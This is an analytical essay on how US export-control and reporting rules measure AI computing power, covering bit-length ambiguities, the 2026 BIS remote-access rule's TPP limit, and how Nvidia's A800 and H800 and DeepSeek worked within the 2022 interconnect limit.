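| 8 bits, dense | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8 bits, sparse | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

SemiAnalysis put the speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 99 exaflops at 16 bits, which is just under the limit, and 198 exaflops at 8 bits, which is nearly twice the limit. The foreign customer's 30,000 chips would also come within the definition if their speed were calculated from sparse 8-bit figures.

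A careful reader could narrow this down from the wording of the limit, which applied to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity "for training AI". The first phrase points to the fastest format. The second arguably excludes the sparse figures because, as Clark explained, the doubling from sparsity generally doesn't matter in training. He added that a reader could not learn this from the datasheet: "you just have to know!" Some companies had already trained models at 8 bits, so the best reading in 2023 was probably the dense 8-bit figure, or about 50,500 chips.

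*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* gave almost the same answer, 50,000 chips, but put the training limit at 28 million H100-hours. That implies 990 trillion operations per second for each chip, half the speed used to calculate the 50,000. The two figures are consistent if the calculation assumed that chips run at half their peak speed during training, but the post contained no such explanation. A compliance officer who relied on it would not have known which speed to use.

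The best reading would also have changed over time, because what counts as a speed "for training AI" depends on how people train. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* traced how slowly the field moves to shorter numbers. A cluster could therefore cross the limit several years after it was built, with no new chips, because 4-bit training had become normal. The gap between 16-bit and 4-bit speeds is wide on newer hardware. For the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, Nvidia's headline speed is 360 thousand trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,440 thousand trillion at 4 bits. At those speeds, a cluster would reach the limit with about 278 racks at 16 bits or about 69 at 4 bits.

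The training limit had no bit length either, but that omission is easier to defend because the operations in a training run can be counted afterwards, whereas a cluster's peak is a claim about operations it might perform. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommended counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, on the grounds that a model's abilities depend mainly on the number of operations. This recommendation isn't obviously self-serving, because discounting operations on shorter numbers would bring fewer models over the limit. Equal counting does make the limit cheaper to reach. Clark estimated that 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 8 bits would take 35 million H100-hours, or about $69 million. At 16 bits, both figures would roughly double.

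The order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters in operations per second, without specifying the bit length of those operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security had published a solution that same month, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by their bit length. A threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would have meant about 101,000 H100s, whether the owner counted at 16 bits or at 8.

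### The reporting rule that BIS proposed

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) kept both numbers but changed how companies would count. They would measure a cluster's speed as its theoretical maximum "without sparsity". A note added that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. This clarification was useful because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns, some profilers (programs that count operations as a model runs) treat it as one. The draft also dropped the order's definition of an operation. A literal reader of that definition could have counted a multiply-accumulate as three operations, because storing the result is an "assignment".

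Removing sparsity narrowed the range for the H100 from between 25,000 and 101,000 chips to between 50,500 and 101,000. BIS did not add a bit length, which is odd because the note on multiply-accumulates uses the same formula, D = A × B + C, as the definition of TPP, where the bit length comes next. Whoever wrote the note very probably had the export rule at hand. BIS did not explain the omission. It may have been an oversight, or BIS may have wanted the fastest format to count and thought "theoretical maximum" was enough.

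The network condition also changed, from over 100 gigabits per second to over 300, and the machines no longer had to be in a single data centre. The higher threshold excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site requirement brought in clusters spread over several sites. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) described the new figure simply as a higher threshold. Data-centre links commonly run at 100, 200 or 400 gigabits per second, so a limit of 300 would fall between the last two. But the draft did not specify whether to measure one cable or everything that leaves a machine. A server with eight 200-gigabit links is below the limit if each link is measured separately and far above it if they are added together.

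Commenters had a month to raise such points, but five organisations that replied on the last day, 11 October, did not. Two trade groups came closest. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) pointed out that companies calculate training computation in different ways and asked BIS to adopt the Forum's principles. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) also wanted consistent guidance and cited the same principles. However, those principles deal with models and offer no method for rating a cluster.

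The other three had different concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested annual instead of quarterly reports and asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already declared. Hodan Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, objected to computing limits as such. Chaudhry wanted a register of large groups of chips, which he defined by the order's old criteria of 100 gigabits per second and a single data centre, although the draft he was commenting on had replaced both.

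The entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not finalised in November 2024, and the order behind it was revoked two months later. The missing bit length was an error in the text, and probably a miscommunication, since nothing suggests that the White House wanted a limit that could vary fourfold for the same chip. The phrase "without sparsity" looks like a partial correction. The practical effect of the missing bit length is hard to judge because BIS expected at most 15 companies to report and planned to send each of them follow-up questions, which could have included the number format. But a company that counted at 16 bits and came out just below the limit would never have received the questions.

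## The November 2026 rule on renting chips from abroad

Three years after the executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit on rented computing power, this time in a unit that accounts for bit length. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance of all the chips in a group added together. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

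BIS issued this as an interim final rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The same document requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightens the rules on what foundries may attest about the chips they make, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Is renting an export?

Chinese companies that could not buy H100s had been renting them in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. This seemed to be legal, because BIS had advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according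 to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that foreign customers could use programs on a US server from abroad without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download the code.

The advice described the hardware accurately. The customer sends data and instructions, the chip processes them where it is, and the customer gets the results back. But an engineer who wants to know whether a company can train a large model will count the operations available to it, and a rented chip performs as many as an owned one. BIS's lawyers had correctly answered a different question, about the movement of goods.

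The new rule still regulates the hardware. It requires a licence for an export, a re-export or a "transfer (in-country)" to a data centre that serves the covered companies above the limit. In the EAR, a transfer (in-country) is a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. An engineer would expect a transfer to involve moving something, but under this definition a chip can be transferred without leaving its rack. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation.

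An article in the National Law Review (2026) points out an odd result of this approach. The rule doesn't cover computing power rented from Texas, because chips there haven't been exported. A Chinese company therefore triggers a licence requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not by renting 10,000 in Texas, even though the chips do the same work in both places. This difference comes from the reach of export law, so it doesn't show that the drafters misunderstood data centres.

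It is disputed whether export law covers even the Malaysian case. WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate the service of providing computing power. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended BIS's authority to cloud services, but Congress has not done so. BIS can answer that it has long restricted what foreign buyers do with US hardware, and that renting out a chip is a use of it. This argument is stronger for new shipments and changes of use than for data centres that were already serving covered companies. Those data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, although neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

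BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. In October of that year it began to require licences for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It now interprets those words as covering a company that remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's "total compute", and it asks companies that violated the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. The 2023 text did not expressly mention renting, and the advice of 2009 and 2014 supported the opposite reading. Exporters had good reason to think "for an entity" referred to the owner of the chips.

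The 50 percent test and the new limit also apply to different data centres. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. The older control applies on BIS's reading, but the 600 chips have an aggregate TPP of 9.5 million, which is below the new limit. If a site has 20,000 H100s and a Chinese company rents 1,000 of them, the company has 5 percent of the capacity and only the new control applies.

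WilmerHale adds that the rule does not define "remote access", even though its title uses the phrase. The January 2026 rule on exports to China, published in the Federal Register, also used it, in a condition that buyers must screen out "unauthorized remote access". Engineers usually take remote access to mean logging in to a machine from somewhere else, while lawyers discussing this rule mean renting capacity in someone else's data centre. The missing definition has limited effect, because the new limit applies to providing "access" to companies from certain countries, wherever their staff are. Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia and worked inside the data centre would still be getting access for their employer. It is harder to determine how much computing power a customer has access to.

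In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing the rule. The release doesn't mention any disagreement or show whether BIS's engineers or advisory committees worked on the limit.

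### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

BIS did not express the limit as a number of chips, so the National Law Review article made rough estimates from the TPP of common chips. The table uses the article's TPP figures to calculate the largest number of chips within the limit, and also gives their combined speed at 16 bits, without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Combined 16-bit speed, thousand trillion operations per second |
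|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 749 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 749 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 749 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 500 |

For three of the four chips, TPP works as BIS designed it, and the customer gets the same speed whichever one it rents. The B300 is different because Nvidia expanded its 4-bit hardware and left the 16-bit speed about the same. TPP is based on the highest value, so a customer who trains at 16 bits gets a third less speed from B300s.

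Small differences between specifications can matter near the limit. For the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300-type chips, the article used 54,000 TPP per chip and calculated that three racks would stay within the limit, at 11.7 million. But Nvidia claims a higher speed for the chips in this rack, about 1,080 thousand trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for all 72. Multiplied by 4, that is 4.32 million TPP per rack, or nearly 13 million for three. BIS tells exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so three racks probably exceed the limit.

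The limit is on speed, so it doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. A customer that achieves 40 percent of that speed for a year performs about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without the data centre exceeding the limit. Renting 1,500 H100s for one month triggers the licence requirement, because their aggregate TPP is 23.7 million, almost twice the limit. At the same utilisation, those chips perform only 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that month, about a sixth as much.

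A cluster under the limit could still train a model like V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, but it would take longer. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That cluster has an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. With 757 chips, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months instead of two. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 order, would take those 757 chips more than ten years at 16 bits, or about half that at 8 bits.

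The rule limits speed, although BIS described its target as data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute", which sounds like a total. BIS probably chose speed deliberately, because it has practical advantages. An exporter needs to know before shipment whether a data centre is over the limit. It can ask the data centre how many chips the covered companies will be able to use, but nobody can measure how much computation those companies perform until afterwards. A limit on totals might also force an operator to cut off a customer halfway through a training run. A limit on speed still restricts the largest single run, since developers rarely want to train one model for years. In three months, a customer at the limit can perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

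These are good reasons, though they don't rule out every limit on totals. Cloud companies often rent out chips for a fixed term and bill by the chip-hour, so a contract for 1,500 H100s for one month is enough to calculate the most computing the customer could do. A limit in TPP-hours could therefore be checked at signing too, as long as someone kept track of renewals. It would suit data centres better than chip sellers, who ship hardware that will serve many customers over several years. The speed limit is simpler for the seller, but a short, harmless job may need a licence when a longer, much larger one doesn't. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the short job may still go ahead after a delay.

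### Shared chips and linked sites

The clause that sets the limit on computing speed refers to providing "access to" a quantity of TPP, but it doesn't specify a period of time or how to count chips that customers share. Suppose a Chinese company can use 3,000 H100s for six hours each night, and other customers have them for the rest of the day. The company has access to 47.5 million TPP if the chips are counted in full, but 11.9 million, just within the limit, if the count is averaged over the day. Counting them in full fits the wording better, since the company can use all 3,000 chips at once each night, but an operator would want that confirmed in writing.

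A similar problem arises when the customer rents no particular chips. According to WilmerHale, the control can apply when a data centre serves a permitted customer that in turn trains or provides AI models for a covered company. If that permitted customer runs a chatbot on 1,600 H100s and 5 percent of the requests come from Chinese companies, those companies could be counted as having access to 25 million TPP or to 1.3 million. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that customers may share resources, that workloads may move between facilities, and that intermediaries may hide who benefits. Morrison Foerster lists the aggregation method among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

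Whose use counts is somewhat clearer. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre, so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit.

BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", to stop operators from splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Data centres are linked if a network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The executive order set a minimum network speed, but the new definition depends on what the network is for. An operator therefore can't escape it by installing a slightly slower cable, though it is also harder to apply. Many cloud companies copy data and move work among most of their sites, so under a strict reading, a worldwide business might count as a single data centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider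 separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest.

The definition covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". This distinction will puzzle a network engineer, because every digital link runs over something physical, whether fibre, copper or radio. The drafters may have wanted to include sites linked by the public internet as well as those linked by a dedicated cable. If so, the wording covers many pairs of sites that could not usefully train a model together, because during training the chips must exchange far more data than an ordinary internet connection carries. An engineer would probably have asked for a minimum speed, or for a test of whether one job can run across both sites.

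Renting from separate operators is a bigger gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected businesses, for a total of 3,500, and none of the five would exceed the limit. The company would struggle to train one large model across the sites, so the rule would still mostly limit its largest single run. But it could run five smaller experiments at once, or answer users' questions from all five sites, since neither needs fast connections between them. If the company linked the sites with its own software, they might count as "digitally-linked", but the operators might not know about each other's contracts.

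### Duties after delivery

The chip seller has to make many of these judgements. BIS expects it to obtain information on how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether persons in China or the other listed countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This may happen even when the data centre withholds information only because its contracts are confidential.

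A seller that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that switching the chips to the restricted use later requires authorisation from BIS, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). Whoever makes the switch must get that authorisation, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. Legal 500 describes a continuing duty to monitor, under which a party that later learns of the restricted use may have to notify BIS and seek authorisation.

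In a data centre, a change of use can take seconds and involve no human decision. If covered companies are using 750 H100s and one of them requests ten more, the scheduling software will normally supply them from whatever is free. That brings the total to 12.03 million TPP, and the operator may have made an unlicensed transfer. To prevent this, engineers have to build the limit into the scheduler. This requires data on each customer's ultimate parent, which companies usually keep in their legal or sales departments.

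Operators that were already serving covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, by the 90-day count. The comment period closes only four weeks earlier. BIS could publish guidance in the meantime, but operators will probably have to choose a counting method before it responds to comments on how to count.

### Recommender systems

The rule has one exclusion based on what the chips compute. Even above the limit, an exporter needs no licence if a "commercial recommender system" is all that the covered companies run in the data centre, but it must tell BIS about this use. Examples include the software that selects videos on a social network or products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things to users. BIS allows this because it considers that such functions do not pose the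 same threat to national security.

No one can tell from the chip whether a system qualifies. The same H100 can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and both jobs consist largely of multiplying and adding. Power use and network traffic may give the operator some clues, but the customer normally controls the software and may encrypt its data. A court applying the 2023 test of whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres could at least look at advertisements. The evidence of what a rented chip computes is mainly contracts, the customer's statements and whatever records the operator is allowed to inspect.

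The boundary of the exclusion is also less clear to an engineer than it may look to a lawyer. WilmerHale says the definition leaves out systems designed or used to generate new content. Legal 500 describes a narrower exclusion, which doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models. Recommender engineers call some systems generative even though they only select existing content. In 2025, for example, the Chinese video company Kuaishou described a recommender called OneRec that produces the identifiers of the next videos to show, one piece at a time, much as a language model produces words. OneRec would probably qualify for the exclusion if the test is whether a system generates new content, but not if the test is whether it incorporates a generative model.

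The exclusion for recommenders is also hard to apply when a data centre has mixed uses. Suppose Chinese companies use 700 H100s in a data centre for recommendations and another 100 to train a language model. If the recommender's chips don't count, the remaining 100 are far below the limit. But WilmerHale describes the exclusion as applying when the data centre provides computing power *only* for a recommender. On that reading, all 800 chips count, for a total of 12.7 million TPP.

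## The October 2022 chip rule and its limit on connection speed

BIS's first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, set thresholds for both how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, whereas the 2026 limit on rented chips covers only calculation speed. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both thresholds. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its controlled A100 that calculated as fast but exchanged data a third more slowly, and so needed no licence.

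### What the first 3A090 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all its inputs and outputs, excluding traffic with working memory. It also set a limit of 4,800 on the chip's calculation speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, a product it later redefined as TPP. A chip reached 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

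The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992. It has 12 direct links to other chips, each carrying 25 gigabytes per second in each direction. "Bidirectional" speed counts both directions, so the links total 600 gigabytes per second. The chip's score is 4 percent above the limit and its connection speed is exactly at the limit, so BIS almost certainly set both limits with this chip in mind.

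BIS intended 3A090 to cover only chips that met both limits. By contrast, a chip falls into 3A991.p, a lower tier that the same rule created for ordinary processors, if it performs 8 trillion operations per second *or* exchanges data at 150 gigabytes per second. That tier carries a licence requirement for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

The drafters wrote the connection limit to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the speed, so that a seller couldn't get around it by slowing a chip down with software that the buyer might remove. This wording suits a processor with fixed circuits better than a chip whose circuits the customer configures. As one commenter pointed out, a configurable chip has no inherent speed of calculation or communication until someone programs it.

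Other technical notes matched the hardware less well. BIS told exporters to count 2*N* − 1 operations for each result produced by certain circuits with *N* inputs. This is correct for a circuit that multiplies *N* inputs by *N* stored weights and adds the products, since it does *N* multiplications and *N* − 1 additions. But BIS also told exporters to count each adjustable weight as an input. For a circuit with four inputs and four weights, exporters would therefore use an *N* of 8 and count 15 operations, where an engineer would count 7.

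BIS also defined bit length as the longest of any input or output, so a literal reader could use the A100's 32-bit totals as its bit length and double its score from 4,992 to 9,984. BIS's examples suggest it expected the lower figure.

The rule counted "bit-manipulation operations" among a chip's operations, and a commenter asked whether it therefore covered the chips inside network routers and switches. The connection limit would not have excluded them, because a leading switch chip of the time moved 3,200 gigabytes per second in each direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or to parts designed for it. This is a miscommunication in the strict sense, though a small one that BIS could settle with an explanation.

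### Why connection speed seemed a fair test

Officials had known since the 1990s that buyers could get around a limit on single machines by joining many of them together. A limit on connection speed was a sensible response, because connection speed indicates how well a chip works with others. Training clusters depend on chips working together, while a graphics card in a gaming computer mostly works alone.

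Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, told companies at a briefing a few days after the rule came out that BIS had written the measures narrowly to limit their effect on commerce (Kendler, 2022, *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*). They applied only to chips that could both calculate very fast and send information to other chips very fast.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, understood the connection limit in the same way. Its paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* says the limit targeted chips designed for data-centre networks, and China could still buy chips that work in individual computers, such as game consoles. Consoles are a poor example because they didn't need the exemption; a PlayStation 5's graphics processor scores about 330, far below 4,800.

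One example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale five days after BIS released the rule. It performs about 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying those two numbers gives a score of nearly 5,300. The card has no direct links to other cards, and its connection to the host computer carries 64 gigabytes per second. Without the connection limit, a seller would have needed a licence to send this card to a video-game player in Shanghai.

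### Four chips under the two limits

Nvidia's next data-centre chip, the H100, was well above both limits, and Nvidia made a version of it for China too, the H800. The table gives figures for the versions that go into eight-chip servers. The connection total includes the ordinary link to the host computer because BIS counted "all inputs and outputs".

| Chip | Speed × bit length | Direct links, GB/s | Total with host link, GB/s | Licence for China under the 2022 limits |
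|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 528 | No |

A later CSIS analysis puts the speed of the H800's links at 300 gigabytes per second, but most other accounts give 400, which is very probably right. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on these chips, wrote in a 2025 paper on the hardware that the speed of the H800's direct links had dropped from 900 to 400. It put the speed in one direction at 200, of which about 160 was achievable in practice. The total of 400 also matches eight links at 50 gigabytes per second each, the same number of links as on the A800. The discrepancy has no legal effect because both figures are below the limit.

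The H800 is also much slower than the H100 at 64-bit calculations, performing about 1 trillion operations per second instead of 67 trillion, but the two chips are equally fast at the bit lengths that AI developers use.

Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which addressed the drafters' wording about programmable chips. The company had permanently lowered the chip's connection speed, as the rule allowed. Biren, a Chinese chip designer, apparently took the same approach. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that the connection speed listed for the BR100 on Biren's website had dropped from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. The US limit also mattered to Biren because it relied on a foundry in Taiwan.

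One commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the transfer rate. BIS replied in 2023 that it was keeping the transfer rate limit in the revised entry and had clarified the technical notes. But the revised 3A090 in the same document has no limit on connection speed, only on processing performance and its density. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, in which case BIS considered keeping the limit until fairly late.

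### What a slower link costs in training

The effect of the speed limit depends on how developers divide the work among chips. In one common arrangement, the eight chips in a server each hold an eighth of every layer of the model. For each layer, the chips add up their partial results four times, twice as data moves forward through the model and twice as corrections move back. GPT-3 represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 12,288 numbers. In a model with layers that wide, each chip performs about 1.36 billion operations per token in each layer and sends about 172,000 bytes, if the chips use a standard method to add up the results at 16 bits.

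The next table converts these amounts into time, assuming the chips calculate at half their peak speed, the links run at full speed, and the chips wait during each exchange.

| Chip | Calculating, millionths of a second | Exchanging data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8.7 | 0.57 | 9.3 |
| A800 | 8.7 | 0.86 | 9.6 |
| H100 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| H800 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 3.6 |

On these assumptions, the A800 is about 3 percent slower than the A100, and the H800 is about 15 percent slower than the H100. The newer H800 loses more because its link speed was cut by more than half, and because a chip that calculates faster spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. China could buy the H800 without a licence but not the A100, even though the H800 would train this model about two and a half times as fast.

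This estimate covers only one model and one way of dividing it, but it agrees with industry accounts. Experts told Reuters in May 2023 that Nvidia's slower chips might take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Chinese buyers still benefited greatly from the chips. Tencent estimated that its H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days on its older equipment to 4.

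The estimate also leaves out traffic between servers, which the 2022 limit barely affected. A chip's direct links mostly join it to the seven other chips in its server. Data travels to the thousands of other chips in a cluster through network cards. In DeepSeek's H800 cluster, each chip had a card that carried 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is also typical of H100 clusters. BIS wanted to stop China from joining chips into large clusters, but most of the speed it counted was between chips in the same server. The links within a server and the network between servers are separate bottlenecks, although slow links within a server push more traffic onto the network.

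### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the most detailed public account of training on these chips. The company avoided dividing each layer among the chips in a server, the arrangement in the example above, and found other ways to fit the model into memory. This removed much of the traffic that would have benefited most from the H100's faster links.

V3 creates a different kind of traffic because it sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts, which may be on other servers. DeepSeek found that exchanging this data between servers would take about as long as the calculation. Its engineers wrote software that handles two batches at once, so that a chip calculates on one while it sends and receives the other. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token's data crossed the slow network once per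 server, then spread over the direct links inside that server, which were about three times as fast.

DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, about 15 percent, to manage communication, leaving fewer for computation. Some of that communication work would have been necessary on H100s too, because the network between servers is the same. The company also had to write unusually low-level code for the chip, which takes time and skilled people.

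In its 2025 paper, DeepSeek reported that training V3 used about 39 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. This is within the range that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, but the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. V3 performed most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, so it used less than 20 percent of that peak. V3 also has a very different design from Meta's model. Since DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, its figures can't isolate the effect of the H800's slower links. They do show that a capable developer could train a leading model on H800s.

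Evidence from an older cluster is mixed. In 2024, DeepSeek's engineers described a system they had built from about 10,000 A100s in ordinary expansion slots, at first with no direct links between the chips. They reported performance close to that of Nvidia's own servers at about half the cost. But when they turned to large language models, they added bridges to link the chips in pairs. Connection speed mattered for the work that most worried BIS, though a good deal less than its rule implied.

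### Misjudgement, compromise or the fate of any limit

Some of the gap was a deliberate compromise. Kendler's briefing and the different wording of the lower tier both indicate that BIS chose to control fewer chips to spare ordinary commerce. That explains why 3A090 had a connection limit, but not why the limit was 600 gigabytes per second. A limit of 200 would also have spared the RTX 4090, and Nvidia would have had to cut the A800's and H800's links much further to sell them without a licence.

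BIS might also have wanted to leave American companies a product to sell to Chinese data centres. A chip-industry executive suggested something similar to Reuters in 2023, arguing that officials had to avoid immediate disruption while degrading China's capability over time. On that view, the H800 was acceptable because its slower connections would matter more as models grew. But BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most buyers of controlled chips, and it would be odd to refuse the A100 on national security grounds while knowingly allowing a chip with three times its processing speed.

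Companies would have designed a product to fit any fixed limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) asked BIS whether its limits would stay the same as technology advanced, and warned that laptops, phones and even cars might eventually exceed them. But some limits force a designer to give up more than others. If BIS had limited processing alone, a chip for China would have had to score below 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. Buyers could have made up some of the difference by using more chips, but they would have needed more power, space and connections. Because 3A090 covered only chips that met two conditions, Nvidia could choose which one to miss. It chose to reduce connection speed, which hurt its customers less, and could then raise processing speed as far as it liked.

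Engineers could have predicted this weakness before October 2022. Nvidia had announced the H100 that March, and arithmetic like that above would have shown the effect of slower links. BIS wrote in 2023 that, after the rule took effect, it had learned that additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The physical evidence supports BIS's account. Officials most likely wanted a narrow rule and overestimated how much a slower connection would hurt training.

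It is harder to say whether engineers and lawyers misunderstood each other. BIS stated that it had consulted its technical advisory committees before publication. The Semiconductor Industry Association understood that the consultation took place in a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe", which limited its value. There is no public record of what the committees said about the 600 figure. The published connection limit was clear enough for Nvidia to design to it, so the lawyers seem to have written down what they were told. The mistake was probably in the technical estimate behind the number.

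Public warnings about the problem are hard to find from before Nvidia made it obvious. BIS had asked in the rule whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted. In November 2022, Reuters revealed the A800 and quoted Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, who thought the chip looked like a repackaged A100. Two months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association filed 17 pages of comments without mentioning the connection limit. Its members had little reason to raise it, since the gap let them keep selling chips.

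BIS's 2023 summary of comments lists 78 topics, and none is a warning that a designer could slow a chip's links without changing its processor. Somebody may have raised the point in a confidential filing, since BIS credited "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community" with bringing new concerns to light.

### Where a supercomputer ends

The October 2022 rule also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers, including parts that would otherwise need no licence. The limit was 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A BIS note related this volume to racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet and to 6,400 square feet of floor, which is enough for 400 racks side by side with no aisles.

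Modern chips can reach the 100-petaflop threshold in far less space than the definition's 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s provide that speed at 64 bits, and they fit in 47 racks with four eight-chip servers in each. The volume limit also makes the definition depend on where the racks are placed. If an operator divides the same racks between two distant halls and joins them with optical cable, there may be no 41,600-cubic-foot space that contains enough of them to meet the definition, even though the machine can do nearly the same work. BIS's note allows for empty space between racks and for adjacent floors, but it doesn't specify what shape the space may have or whether the air above the racks counts.

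The rule's definition of a supercomputer was also ambiguous about bit length. Nvidia's chips support a format called TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits but uses only 19 of them in multiplication. The H800 performs 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and about 495 trillion in TF32. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips therefore reach 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit operations, which is below the limit, or more than 1,000 in TF32, which is above it. BIS wrote "single-precision (32-bit)", which most engineers would take to exclude TF32, so by their reading the cluster that trained V3 was not a supercomputer.

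In her briefing, Kendler described computers of at least 100 petaflops as "exascale supercomputers", but engineers use "exascale" for 1,000 petaflops. She also advised exporters to ask BIS for guidance if they knew a system's speed but not its "physical floor space", although the legal test uses volume. Companies that relied only on the briefing could have misjudged which machines the rule covered.

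Commenters asked what counts as part of one system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written in a note that a typical supercomputer has thousands of "closely coupled compute cores", and one commenter asked whether the type of connection mattered. BIS answered that it meant cores working in parallel in the same location over a fast network, such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers joined over long distances through the internet did not qualify. This answer does not cover two buildings on one campus joined by a private cable.

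Another commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. A customer's accurate statement about its system might therefore be false a month after the sale. BIS replied that it would keep adding supercomputer operators to its list of restricted parties. It didn't expect exporters to collect a statement from every computer user in China, but they had to consider the information that reached them in the normal course of business.

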